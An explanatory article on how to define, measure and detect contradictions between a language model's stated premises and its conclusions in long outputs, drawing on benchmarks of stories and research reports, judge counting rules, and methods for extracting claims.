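# Detecting when a model's conclusions contradict its stated premises

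## What counts as a contradiction between a premise and a conclusion

People use language models, which are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to draft long documents such as policy reports, market studies and reviews of scientific literature. These documents usually open with premises, such as definitions of key terms, assumptions and limits on what the evidence can show, and end with advice. Sometimes the advice contradicts a premise, and a reader who turns straight to the last page can't tell. A similar problem occurs in contracts, where a recital (an introductory statement of background or purpose, often beginning "whereas") can conflict with an operative provision (the part that creates, transfers or limits rights and duties).

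In an invented example that we will call the pilot report, a city council asks a language model whether to adopt a new programme, and the model writes a 12,000-word report. On the first page, it writes, "A 40-person pilot cannot support any estimate of effect." On the last page, it recommends adopting the programme citywide because the pilot "cut costs by 18%".

### Basic terms

The sentence about the 40 people is a *stated premise*, which is an assumption, definition, limit, assessment or stance that is stated in an output and that later text should be consistent with. The recommendation is the *operative conclusion*, which is the verdict, recommendation or action in an output that a reader would act on. A *contradiction* is a pair of statements about the same thing, under the same conditions, that cannot both be true or cannot both be followed.

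The pilot report contradicts itself only under the last part of that definition. Its two statements could both be true as claims about the world, since the programme might really have cut costs by 18% even though 40 people are too few to show it. They conflict if we read the opening sentence as a rule about what anyone may infer from the pilot. Under that rule, nobody may take an effect size from the pilot, but the recommendation depends on one. Many stated premises are limits or definitions that govern how later text may use evidence or words, and a later sentence can break such a rule even if it is true.

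A text is *consistent* if its parts agree with each other, which a reader can judge from the text alone. The text alone is not enough to judge *faithfulness*, which is whether the stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer.

When an evaluator looks for contradictions, *precision* is the share of flagged contradictions that are real, and *recall* is the share of real contradictions that it flags. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured both for several language models that checked other models' answers for faults, with human labels as the standard. One model, Hy3, had a precision of 48.8% and a recall of 69.8% on contradictions, so about half its flags were false and it missed about three in ten real cases. Its precision was 98.7% on a fault with more obvious surface signs, draft thinking left in the final answer. Both measures depend on what the human labellers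 agreed to call a contradiction.

### Ways a conclusion can break a premise

The pilot report exceeds its own stated limit. Premises can fail in other ways too, and the examples below all come from the same imaginary report.

- Exceeding a stated limit: "A 40-person pilot cannot support any estimate of effect", then "adopt the programme citywide, because the pilot cut costs by 18%".
- Changing a definition: "costs" means staff overtime on page two and the department's entire budget in the recommendation.
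- Dropping an assumption: the forecast assumes that federal funding continues, and the conclusion promises the savings "with or without federal money".
- Reversing an assessment: the supplier's software is "too unreliable for daily use" in section 3 and "a dependable choice" in section 9.
- Claiming more confidence than the evidence allows: the survey is "weak evidence" that residents like the programme, and the conclusion is that they "clearly prefer" it.

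Existing criteria cover much of this but categorize it differently. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the logic of long research reports, groups definitions, premises and quantitative statements under internal consistency and tests whether they stay compatible across a report. Wang and colleagues give shorter examples from puzzles and image questions. In one, an answer first labels option A correct and option B a violation of the conditions, then selects B. In another, the working identifies points 8 and 9 as mandatory stops on a route, but the final route omits them.

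A flat reversal is easy to recognise when the two passages are side by side, but a shift in wording is harder. *RankJudge* (2026) describes a generator of test conversations with planted flaws. Its specification includes a type of self-contradiction that avoids reversals, in which "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors" in a later turn. It is debatable whether this is a contradiction, because a factor can be the primary one and also one of several. Read literally, the two phrases are compatible and differ only in emphasis, whereas "the only factor" would clearly contradict "one of several factors".

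Overstated confidence contradicts a premise only when the output has already assessed the strength of its own evidence. If the imaginary report had never called the survey weak, "clearly prefer" would only be an overclaim. Zhao and colleagues score overclaims under a different dimension, which measures whether a report uses uncertainty, boundary conditions or alternatives to scope its conclusions properly.

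### What is not a contradiction

The contradiction in the pilot report would disappear if the model wrote, just before the recommendation, "Billing records for 2,000 residents, which arrived after the pilot, replace the caution on page one and show the same saving." This is an *announced revision*, a later statement that openly replaces an earlier one, so the reader knows which statement to act on. The judge instructions in *AbductionBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from evidence to the best explanation, make the same exception for step-by-step reasoning. If a model contradicts itself and then corrects or acknowledges the conflict, the judge should treat this as backtracking and not count it as a contradiction. A later step that only adds detail does not count as one either.

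Announcing a revision to a premise removes the contradiction even if the revision is unjustified. The sentence "The caution on page one no longer applies" would also remove it, but would give the reader no reason to believe the 18%.

A writer may also explore an option before rejecting it. If the recommendation appeared in the middle of the report, followed by "That argument fails, because 40 people cannot show an effect, and the city should run a larger trial first," the report would end up giving only one piece of advice. Wang and colleagues define a "hard contradiction" as one where both claims remain active in the final answer, with neither withdrawn nor offered only as an alternative. The claims must also concern the same object, quantity or conclusion, and share the same conditions, time and measurement convention.

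A change of conditions therefore also removes a conflict. The recommendation in the pilot report might read: "This recommendation takes effect only if the trial of 2,000 residents planned for May finds the same saving." The decision then depends on the May trial, and the limit on the pilot still applies. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) make a similar allowance for advice in *MultiChallenge*, a benchmark of long conversations. A model that has recommended one laptop should not later recommend something entirely different "without context", which implies that a change of budget or purpose would justify the switch.

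Hedging words have a weaker effect, which depends on how the premise is worded. The instructions for planting contradictions in business documents in *LegalWiz* (2025) ban "however", "although", "may", "might" and several similar words from the planted sentence, and also bar it from sounding like an exception or an explanation, since any of these could let a reader reconcile the two passages. Wang and colleagues likewise exempt answers that offer alternatives with "possibly" or "probably". But "the pilot may have cut costs by 18%" would still contradict the pilot report's opening sentence, which rules out any estimate of effect, even a tentative one. If the opening sentence had said "the pilot cannot prove an effect", adding "may" would have removed the contradiction.

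Factual error is separate from contradiction. If the city's accounts showed a saving of 8% but the report gave 18% on every page, without the opening caution, the figure would be wrong but the report would be consistent. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026), a framework for interviewing chatbots that play a particular person, scores the two separately. A simulated patient who denies having drug allergies and later reports a severe reaction to penicillin fails on internal consistency. A simulated student whose claimed major does not exist at the stated university fails on external consistency, the agreement of claims with real-world facts.

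A conclusion can also lack support without contradicting a premise. If the opening sentence of the pilot report were deleted, the recommendation would still rest on 40 people, which is poor reasoning, but no premise would rule out that inference. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how models fail when they diagnose faults in cloud computing systems, has separate codes for these failures. Hasty generalization applies when, for example, a model finds one failed login request on one server and concludes that the whole service is down. Internal contradiction requires mutually incompatible statements, and a third code covers failure to revise.

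A metric's name can be misleading about whether it detects contradictions. *Super Research* (2026), a benchmark for highly complex questions, has a metric called logical consistency, which multiplies a measure of coverage by the share of conclusions that valid evidence fully supports. Because the metric tests for support, a report could score well and still violate a limit stated on its own first page.

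Deleting the pilot report's opening caution removes a contradiction but makes the report worse, because the caution was the reader's only warning about the sample. Ranking models only by how often they contradict themselves rewards models that never state limitations, so an evaluator also needs to measure whether the conclusions are supported.

### TVIR's criterion and counting rules

*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed criterion for contradictions in long reports. Its benchmark has 100 research tasks, each calling for a report with text, charts and images, and a language model judges the reports. The judge is told to record an issue when statements in a report, read literally and in context, "cannot all be true at the same time", unless the text explains the conflict, ties the statements to different conditions or updates one of them.

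The instructions then divide contradictions into factual and logical ones. A factual contradiction might be two sample sizes for one dataset, or a single trend that rises in one section and falls in another. Under logical contradictions Ma and colleagues list these four examples:

- The report sets down an explicit premise, an assumption or a condition on when its findings apply, and a later argument or conclusion plainly breaks it in the same context.
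- The report judges a model, strategy or view one way and later characterizes it the opposite way, with no new evidence or conditions.
- The conclusions or recommendations state the opposite of the report's own results, as when "unlikely to succeed" turns into "almost certain to succeed".
- The report labels its results as restricted or non-generalizable and later presents them as broadly applicable without further justification.

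The pilot report fits the first description, and arguably the last. Both descriptions go somewhat beyond the general definition above them, which covers only statements that cannot all be true. This is because a conclusion can violate an applicability condition and still happen to be true. The list is therefore a better guide than the definition to what the judge should catch.

The judge must ignore whether statements are true in the real world. It must also ignore conflicts that would disappear without the citation markers and reference entries. Inconsistent terminology counts only if it leads to a direct contradiction about the same underlying object or result. For example, a report can alternate between "costs" and "spending", but it contradicts itself if it applies the 18% first to overtime and then to the whole budget.

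Each distinct contradiction counts as one issue, however often the report restates it. Several statements that conflict over the same fact or conclusion also count as one issue. For example, the 18% claim counts once even if it appears in the pilot report's summary, in section 9 and in the recommendation, while a change in the meaning of "costs" would be a second issue. The total determines a score out of 100, and the nine systems that Ma and colleagues tested averaged between 76 and 92.

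Other counting rules would give different totals for the same text. The judge in *AbductionBench* marks every earlier step that a later step contradicts without resolution, so a premise that appears in three steps can be marked three times. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* scores contradictions by their impact, giving 1 to a single contradiction with negligible impact and 5 to contradictions that affect three or more of the model's hypotheses. Two evaluators could agree on every contradiction in a report and still publish different numbers, which makes rates from different benchmarks hard to compare.

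### PICON's rules for marking a conflict

The interviews in *PICON* run for 50 turns, and the evaluator, again a language model, checks each answer against earlier ones. Kim and colleagues give it two principles. The first is to prefer explicit statements to implied ones. If a persona has said "I am single", a passing mention of parents-in-law in a denial does not override that statement. The second is charity, so when a statement can be read with or without a conflict, the evaluator must choose the reading without one.

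An answer counts as a conflict if it gives an attribute a value clearly incompatible with an earlier one (an age of 30, then 40), if it is logically inconsistent with earlier statements, or if it contradicts itself. An answer can be inconsistent with several earlier statements taken together even if it is consistent with each one alone. For example, one persona named its spouse, then said that the person of that name had died in 2004, and later said that the marriage took place in 2018.

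*PICON*'s evaluator does not count refusals or admissions of uncertainty as conflicts. When two older answers disagree, it flags a new answer only if that answer explicitly repeats or reinforces the contradiction. Repetition can therefore raise the number of flagged answers in *PICON*, but it never raises the count in *TVIR*.

People seem able to apply these instructions consistently. Five annotators labelled 200 interview turns and reached an agreement of 0.885 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. But interview answers are short and mostly biographical, so this figure may not apply to a hedged limit in a 12,000-word report.

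The pilot report's contradiction still counts under both principles. Its premise is explicit. If the first page had contained only "the pilot was small", the evaluator would have had to infer the limit, and the preference for explicit statements would count against a flag. Charity would favour reading "cut costs by 18%" as a plain record of what happened to 40 people's bills if the phrase appeared in a table of results. In the recommendation, however, it follows "because", and a reason for citywide adoption has to involve the programme's effect on people outside the pilot.

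Ma and colleagues take the opposite approach to doubtful cases and ask their judge to be as strict as possible. A strict judge should have higher recall and lower precision than a charitable one, so the two could disagree about a case like "primary factor" and "one of several factors". An evaluator can combine the two instructions by searching strictly for possible contradictions and then reading each pair of passages it finds charitably.

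## How contradictions grow with the length of an output

A longer output usually contains more contradictions because it contains more statements, even if the rate of contradictions stays constant. If a model contradicts itself once every 10,000 words on average, a 20,000-word report will have about two contradictions and a 50,000-word report about five, but the last page of the longer report is no more likely to contain one than the tenth page. Consistency *decays* only if later pages are more likely to contain a contradiction than earlier ones.

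If contradictions occur at a constant rate throughout a report, an evaluator can check a sample of pages from anywhere and scale up the result. But if they become more frequent as the report goes on, the sample has to include the end, where the recommendations usually are.

Consistency may decline as a text gets longer, because a contradiction needs two statements and the number of pairs grows faster than the length. A text with 100 statements has 4,950 pairs, and a text with 200 has 19,900. If every pair had the same small chance of conflicting, doubling the length would roughly quadruple the contradictions and double the rate per page. But most pairs concern unrelated things and can't conflict. In the pilot report, only sentences that use the pilot as evidence can contradict the opening caution, and a 12,000-word report might contain three such sentences or thirty.

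### Stories of up to 12,000 words

Most measurements of how contradictions grow with length come from fiction. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a benchmark of 2,000 prompts that each ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They took existing stories from seven public collections and had OpenAI's o4-mini model rewrite each one as a writing task. The tasks are to write from a minimal setup (751 prompts), continue a fragment (432), expand an outline (422), or fill in the middle between a beginning and an ending (395). They also used o4-mini to check the finished stories for 19 types of error in timeline and plot, characters, the rules of the fictional world, factual detail and style.

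Some of these types, such as a sudden change of tone, are not contradictions in the sense used here, but a character's blue eyes turning emerald eleven paragraphs later clearly is one. The type closest to a broken premise is a "core rules violation". The judge's instructions give the example of a world where even a single major spell drains the caster, but a character later casts three without effort.

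Raw error counts would favour models that write short stories, so Li and colleagues use *consistency error density*, the number of reported contradictions per 10,000 words:

density = errors ÷ (words ÷ 10,000)

An 8,000-word story with two errors has a density of 2.5 errors per 10,000 words. A model's score is the average density of its stories, so short and long stories count equally. Li and colleagues illustrate the measure with five invented stories that have 6 errors in 32,800 words, but they divide total errors by total words and get 1.83. Averaging the five densities, as their definition requires, would give 1.43.

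The results for four of the models, all from 2024 or 2025, show how far counts and densities can diverge.

| Model | Average words per story | Average errors per story | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.541 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-4o's error density was six times as high because its stories were much shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had almost the same error density, but Claude's stories contained more than twice as many errors on average.

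Li and colleagues also plotted errors against story length for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and report that errors grew roughly linearly. If the line passes through zero, the number of errors per word is constant, as we would expect if the models don't become more error-prone as a story gets longer.

The correlation between length and errors was 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The higher figure does not mean that DeepSeek's errors increase faster with length, because a correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, not how steep the line is. The plot shows averages for groups of stories of similar length. If the correlations were calculated from those averages, they leave out most of the variation between individual stories.

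Even at a constant error density, longer stories are more likely to contain at least one error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.37 errors per story. If errors occur at random and independently, the chance of a story having none is e^−0.37, or 0.69, so about 31% of stories contain at least one. At double the length, the average is 0.74 errors and about 52% of stories contain at least one. At 100,000 words, the average would be about 4.1 and the share 98%. An evaluator who records only whether each output contains a contradiction would therefore see the share rise from 31% to 98%, even though the number of errors per word stayed constant.

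The 31% is only a rough guide. Errors of different types tend to occur in the same stories, which lowers the share of stories affected for a given average. But the judge found only 55% of the errors planted in a test, so the true average is probably higher than 0.37.

The models in ConStory-Bench also largely chose their own lengths. The longer stories may have had more complicated plots, which would produce more errors regardless of length. In *ConWriter*, a different group (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) set minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words for the same 20 ConStory-Bench prompts, again with o4-mini as the judge. Three newer models writing without extra tools had average error densities of 0.41, 0.44 and 0.36 at those lengths, respectively. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 1.07 to 0.64 to 0.66, and Qwen3.5-Plus went from 0.17 to 0.41 to 0.33.

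The scores don't rise steadily with length, but 20 stories are too few to rule out a modest rise. Qwen3.5-Plus's score of 0.17 at 3,000 words corresponds to one error across all 20 stories, so a second error would have doubled it.

### Where in a story the errors occur

Decay within a story should also shift contradictions toward the end. If they occurred at a constant rate, their average position would be halfway through the story.

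Li and colleagues recorded where each fact first appears and where the text contradicts it, as a percentage of the story's length. They say the contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through, but most of the averages they give for seven types of error are earlier. Only contradictory dates, at 48.9%, and mismatched quantities, at 40.6%, fall inside that range. Core rules violations average 39.4%, and confusions of narrative perspective only 12.2%.

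Every average position is in the first half of the story, which counts against decay if the judge detects errors equally well throughout. A judge that lists early errors but misses later ones would produce the same pattern.

On average, the distance between a fact and its contradiction was 31.0% of the story's length for geography, 23.4% for core rules and 4.7% for perspective. In the pilot report, the caution is on the first page and the recommendation on the last, a distance of nearly 100%. Contradictions in the stories typically span much less text, so they are weak evidence about how often a conclusion contradicts a premise on the first page.

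Li and colleagues also asked whether models are less certain when they make these errors. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token. *Entropy* measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is zero when one candidate has all the probability and one bit when two are equally likely. For a set of candidates with probabilities p, the formula is

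entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

In stories by two small Qwen3 models, the average entropy was higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole. It was 1.28 bits against 1.14 for the larger model (12% higher) and 1.28 against 1.07 for the smaller one (19% higher). Li and colleagues suggest using high entropy to trigger a check.

That may be worth trying, but a difference in averages doesn't show how well the warning would work. Passages that introduce names, dates and numbers probably have high entropy even when they are correct, because many continuations are possible. A fairer test would compare erroneous passages with correct passages of the same kind and count the false alarms. The warning could also miss the contradiction in the pilot report, because a model that has just written "the pilot cut costs by" may assign "18%" a very high probability, which would make the entropy low.

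### Stories of up to 100,000 words

In September 2026, Wan and Chen extended the measurements to the length of a novel in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. They first found that the original method breaks down. When a judge read complete stories of 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words, the reported density of contradictions fell by about 40% at each step, from 1.47 to 0.87 to 0.50, which would mean that longer stories are more consistent.

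Part of the fall in density comes from how errors are counted. The density is based on how many of the 19 error types appear at least once, which according to Wan and Chen is also how the released ConStory-Bench code works. A second error of the same type, such as another mistake about someone's age, adds nothing to the count, so the count levels off in a long story even if the judge catches every error. When every reported contradiction is counted, the density falls more gently, from 1.78 to 1.32 (26%) and then to 0.91 (31%). The number of contradictions per story rose from 3.7 to 9.3 while the length rose fivefold.

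Wan and Chen attribute the fall to the judge, which cannot list every contradiction in such a long text. To address this, they use a *terminal window* of fixed size. They give the judge the whole story, with a marker inserted before the last few chapters so that about 10,000 words follow it. The judge may report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker, but the earlier passage can be anywhere before it. They then calculate the density using only the words in the window. The judge therefore searches a similar amount of text for errors at every story length, but checks it against everything that came before.

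In the pilot report, a window over the last section would catch the recommendation to adopt the programme citywide, because the judge's input would still include the caution on page one. It would miss a contradiction between sections 3 and 4.

Two 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the stories from 100 ConStory-Bench prompts (50 at the greatest length). Both worked chapter by chapter from a fixed outline, with one of two kinds of memory. In one, the model rewrites a summary of the story after each chapter. In the other, which Wan and Chen designed, it keeps structured notes on characters, past events and unresolved plot points, and can look up earlier chapters. The table gives the density of individual contradictions in the final window.

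| Model and memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.17 | 10.92 | 11.46 | 11.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, structured notes | 6.39 | 8.35 | 8.91 | 7.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.65 | 8.97 | 9.10 | 9.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, structured notes | 6.83 | 7.70 | 7.69 | 7.22 |

Density rose in every row between 10,000 and 20,000 words, by 13% to 35%. The design explains at least part of this increase. At 10,000 words, the window covers the entire story, including opening chapters that have hardly any earlier text to contradict. At 20,000 words, every chapter in the window follows roughly 10,000 words of story.

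The more informative change, from 20,000 to 100,000 words, is small. Density rose by 8% and 4% with the summaries and fell by 13% and 6% with the structured notes, although the text before the window had grown about ninefold. If every pair of statements had the same chance of conflicting, density should have risen steeply. Even the small rise with summaries is partly an artefact, because the judge counts abandoned plot threads over the whole story and the formula divides them by the words in the window alone. When abandoned plot threads are excluded, GPT-5.6 Luna's density with summaries fell slightly, from 7.78 to 7.43.

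The effect of story length depended on the type of error. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and summaries, contradictions in what characters remember rose from 1.18 per 10,000 words in the shortest stories to 2.09 in the longest. Core rules violations, the closest match to a broken premise, became less common in all four setups. This may be because the model saw the original prompt and the full outline before writing every chapter, and these often included the rules of the world. Details it invented along the way were kept only in its memory.

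One of Wan and Chen's examples shows how a summary loses such details. In a story by GPT-5.6 Luna, Dr Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. By chapter 36 the summary describes her as "born approximately 1963", and in chapter 38 she gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963. A report written section by section could lose a caution in the same way. If a summary shortened "a 40-person pilot cannot support any estimate of effect" to "the pilot was small", the limit would be missing from the text the model used to write the recommendation.

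Structured notes can also preserve a mistake. In another story, a character called Bishop Armitage in the first chapter becomes Bishop Haldane in a later chapter, and the wrong name stays.

The results could look flat because the judge missed more errors when the conflicting passages were far apart. Wan and Chen tested this by planting 120 explicit contradictions in stories of all four lengths, with up to about 101,000 words between the conflicting passages. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found all 120 and categorized 119 correctly. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge found 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000.

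However, the planted statements were conspicuous, and finding one obvious contradiction is easier than listing many subtle ones. The judge could still miss more of the subtle ones at 100,000 words. Wan and Chen accept that this may explain part of the drop they saw at that length with structured notes.

The study also doesn't cover models writing a very long text in one go. Wan and Chen tried this only at 10,000 words, and just 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts came within 20% of the requested length. The evidence against decay therefore applies to systems that write in chapters and carry an outline and a memory from one chapter to the next.

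### Why densities from different judges can't be compared

Wan and Chen's densities are far higher than those in ConStory-Bench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.52. Li and colleagues used o4-mini as the judge for ConStory-Bench, while Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the higher densities don't show that models became less consistent between the two studies.

The two judges gave very different scores to stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in a single pass. In *ConWriter*, o4-mini gave it a density of 0.66 at 12,000 words, or 1.32 on the five prompts of the type that Wan and Chen used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave it 6.2 at about 9,400 words when counting types of error, and 9.3 when counting individual contradictions. Those scores are about five to seven times as high as 1.32, but the change of judge may not account for the whole gap, because the stories and the judges' instructions also differed.

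The reported density of contradictions depends on the judge's recall and precision as well as on the text. Suppose a text has two real contradictions per 10,000 words. A judge with 50% recall and 90% precision will report about 1.1, since it finds one of the two and adds few false alarms. A judge with 90% recall and 50% precision will report 3.6. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing both judges' recall and precision on that kind of text.

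Judges also differ in how they divide up errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned each planted contradiction to about four types on average, so one mistake could count four times. Wan and Chen also planted 24 pairs of consistent statements, and the judge wrongly reported six of them as contradictions of the type being tested.

Changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the judge. Wan and Chen ran the same judge twice on 20 stories of 10,000 words each, telling it both times to report only errors that came after a marker. They left the marker out of one run and put it before the first chapter in the other. With the marker, the judge reported nearly three times as many errors, with about the same precision.

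Comparisons are safer when the same judge has assessed every text with the same instructions. Even then, comparing texts of different lengths requires evidence that the judge's recall doesn't change with length. The apparent 40% falls came from applying a single judging method to increasingly long stories.

### Research reports

Unlike stories, reports draw on outside sources that may disagree, and they state limits that later sections are supposed to stay within. These differences could matter, so the consistency scores in *TVIR* are a closer comparison for the pilot report than anything in ConStory-Bench. Ma and colleagues' own report-writing system, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored lowest at 76.2, and the commercial system Manus 1.6 scored highest at 92.4.

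Ma and colleagues note that several otherwise strong systems scored relatively low for consistency, "likely because longer and more detailed reports are inherently harder to maintain consistently". They did not test this explanation, but their other scores fit it loosely. The three systems with the highest consistency scores (88.5 to 92.4) had the three lowest scores for depth and breadth of analysis, and the system with the lowest consistency score had the highest score for depth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.0 for consistency with web search alone, and 76.2 inside Ma and colleagues' system, which plans a report and writes it section by section.

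Depth is different from length, though, and these systems also differ in many other ways. The explanation could also mean either of the two claims at the start of this section. *TVIR* scores a count rather than a density, so a system that wrote reports twice as long would score lower even if its rate per page stayed the same. To detect decay, an evaluator would need to divide the counts by the number of words, or ask each system for reports of several lengths on the same task and compare their final sections.

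### Errors that lead to more errors

A drop in accuracy with length is easier to isolate when every step is equally hard. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

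If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t. That chance falls to 50% after about ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Long tasks therefore fail often even when accuracy never drops, just as long stories usually contain an error even when the number of errors per word stays constant.

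Sinha and colleagues had Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes keep a running total, answering each turn without reasoning first. They counted an update as correct if it followed from the model's previous total, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet accuracy per turn declined as the turns went on. For the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

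To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long context reduces accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased, and using a larger model did not remove this effect.

*Thinking models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer, largely avoided this problem. Sinha and colleagues report that earlier mistakes did not affect recent thinking models. Thinking models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn, over 2,100 for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

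Adding numbers is very different from writing a report, and a wrong total is an error but not necessarily a contradiction. Still, a similar process could affect premises. If section 4 of the pilot report treated the 18% as an established saving, sections 5 to 9 might build on section 4 rather than on the caution, much as Dr Vale's altered date of birth persisted once it was in the summary.

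## Listing the premises and conclusions to compare

Wan and Chen found that a judge reading a very long text reports only some of its contradictions. A detector can narrow the task by extracting short lists of premises and conclusions, then comparing every premise with every conclusion.

A text with n claims has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs of claims, so a report with 400 claims has 79,800 pairs. If 15 of those claims are premises and 25 are conclusions, the detector has to compare only 15 × 25 = 375 pairs, less than 0.5% of the total.

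A language model builds the lists by splitting the text into single claims, restoring the context each one leaves out, and marking which are premises and which are conclusions. It then records each claim's conditions and confidence, along with an exact quotation and its position in the text.

### Splitting the text into single claims

A sentence can make several claims, only one of which conflicts with a premise. In *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), a model checked claims against evidence, with and without first splitting them into parts. Splitting raised accuracy from 54% to 80% on SciFact, a collection of dense scientific claims. Tran and colleagues argue that evidence for two parts of a claim can obscure the evidence against a third. On FEVER, where most claims are already simple, accuracy barely changed (89.8% to 90.0%).

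Splitting claims badly can be worse than not splitting them at all. When Tran and colleagues used the splitting prompt from FActScore, an older fact-checking tool, accuracy on claims about Covid fell from 69% to 49%. That prompt tended to split too finely and lose details. In one case "1,000" disappeared from "1,000 years", and in another a report of what people "said they thought" became a plain statement of what they believed. In their own prompt, Tran and colleagues tell the model to keep every name and number, as well as words that express possibility or attribute a claim to someone.

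However, their prompt also has the model split "A because B" into A and B, which would be a mistake in the pilot report. The detector has to keep the link between "the pilot cut costs by 18%" and the recommendation, because without it the statement could look like only a reported result. *TRUST Agents* (2026), a system for checking news claims, stores the split claims with a logical formula connecting them and a list of any causal links. A formula would also preserve an "if", so that "adopt the programme if the May trial finds the same saving" doesn't become an unconditional recommendation.

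Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, note that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York could eventually yield "California exists". The four extraction methods they compared produced between 7,420 and 27,717 claims from the same collection of chatbot answers. The longest list has about 14 times as many pairs to compare as the shortest. For finding contradictions, a claim is small enough when a reader could accept or reject it as a whole.

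### Restoring context

A claim like "It cut them by 18%" can't be compared with other claims until the extractor replaces "it" and "them". Missing context is harder to notice when the claim looks complete. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "John Smith supports government regulations", extracted from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. If Smith opposes regulation of AI, a checker given only the short claim could wrongly mark it false. A detector could likewise wrongly flag a contradiction in a report that describes his views on both subjects.

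Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, puts added context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a reader can see which words it inferred. To test whether claims kept enough context, the researchers wrote a fuller version of each, searched the web for evidence on both versions, and checked whether the missing context changed the verdict or the evidence behind it. About 80% of Claimify's claims passed, compared with 78% to 79% for three other methods. The extraction used GPT-4o, an older model, so current models may do better.

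Splitting can also separate a claim from its context. Tran and colleagues measured the share of names, dates, numbers and similar details that remained after splitting, and found averages between 82% and 100% depending on the model and the text. But they counted a detail as kept if it appeared in any of the resulting claims, so "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" can score 100% even if the claim about the website no longer includes the time. Similarly, if a sentence says that costs and complaints both fell "in the 40-person pilot", the extractor has to attach that phrase to both claims.

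In a long report, the missing context may be many pages away. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (Verma, Lüking and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in full research papers by first having a model write a "paper card" listing the paper's main claims, methods and datasets. The model then reads each sentence within its full section, and a fixed rule replaces phrases such as "our model" with the name on the card.

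A summary like this can hide a changed definition, such as the pilot report's two meanings of "costs". If the extractor copies the definition from page two into its record of the recommendation, the two records will match and the contradiction won't show up. The extractor should take the meaning of a term from the surrounding passage and list the formal definition separately, as a premise.

Some sentences remain ambiguous even in context. Claimify discards them, which is reasonable for fact-checking. A contradiction detector should keep both readings, because the ambiguous sentence may be the premise that matters.

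### Recognising premises and conclusions

Certain words often signal a premise:

- Assumption: "we assume", "provided that", "if current trends continue"
- Scope: "covers only", "excludes", "cannot show"
- Definition: "means", "refers to", "for the purposes of this report"
- Method: "we surveyed", "the sample consists of", "we measured costs by"

Conclusions include recommendations ("should", "we recommend"), verdicts ("the best option", "safe to use") and most statements in an executive summary. They also include actions. If a model has sent the supplier an order for the citywide programme, the order is a conclusion even if the phrase "we recommend" never appears in the report.

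Words such as "should" are only clues that a sentence gives advice. "Readers should note that the pilot had 40 participants" contains "should" but states a limitation. Metropolitansky and Larson give the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be advice or something a company has already done, and only the line that introduces the list shows which.

Many reports put their conclusions first, in an executive summary, and state the limits later or only in a footnote. The detector should therefore compare premises and conclusions regardless of which comes first. It also needs to extract claims from footnotes, captions and appendices, and link each note to the sentence or figure it qualifies. If the pilot report's caution appeared only under a table, an extractor that read just the main text would miss it.

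The extractor should also record who makes each claim. Verma and colleagues separate a paper's own claims from those it attributes to earlier research. If the pilot report quotes the supplier as calling its software dependable, the extractor should attribute that claim to the supplier rather than to the report.

Standard fact-checking extractors are a poor fit for this work because they keep only verifiable statements. Claimify discarded advice to use public transport because it was a recommendation, and a sentence about what regenerative medicine "could" do because it was speculation. It would probably discard the pilot report's recommendation too and keep only the 18% figure.

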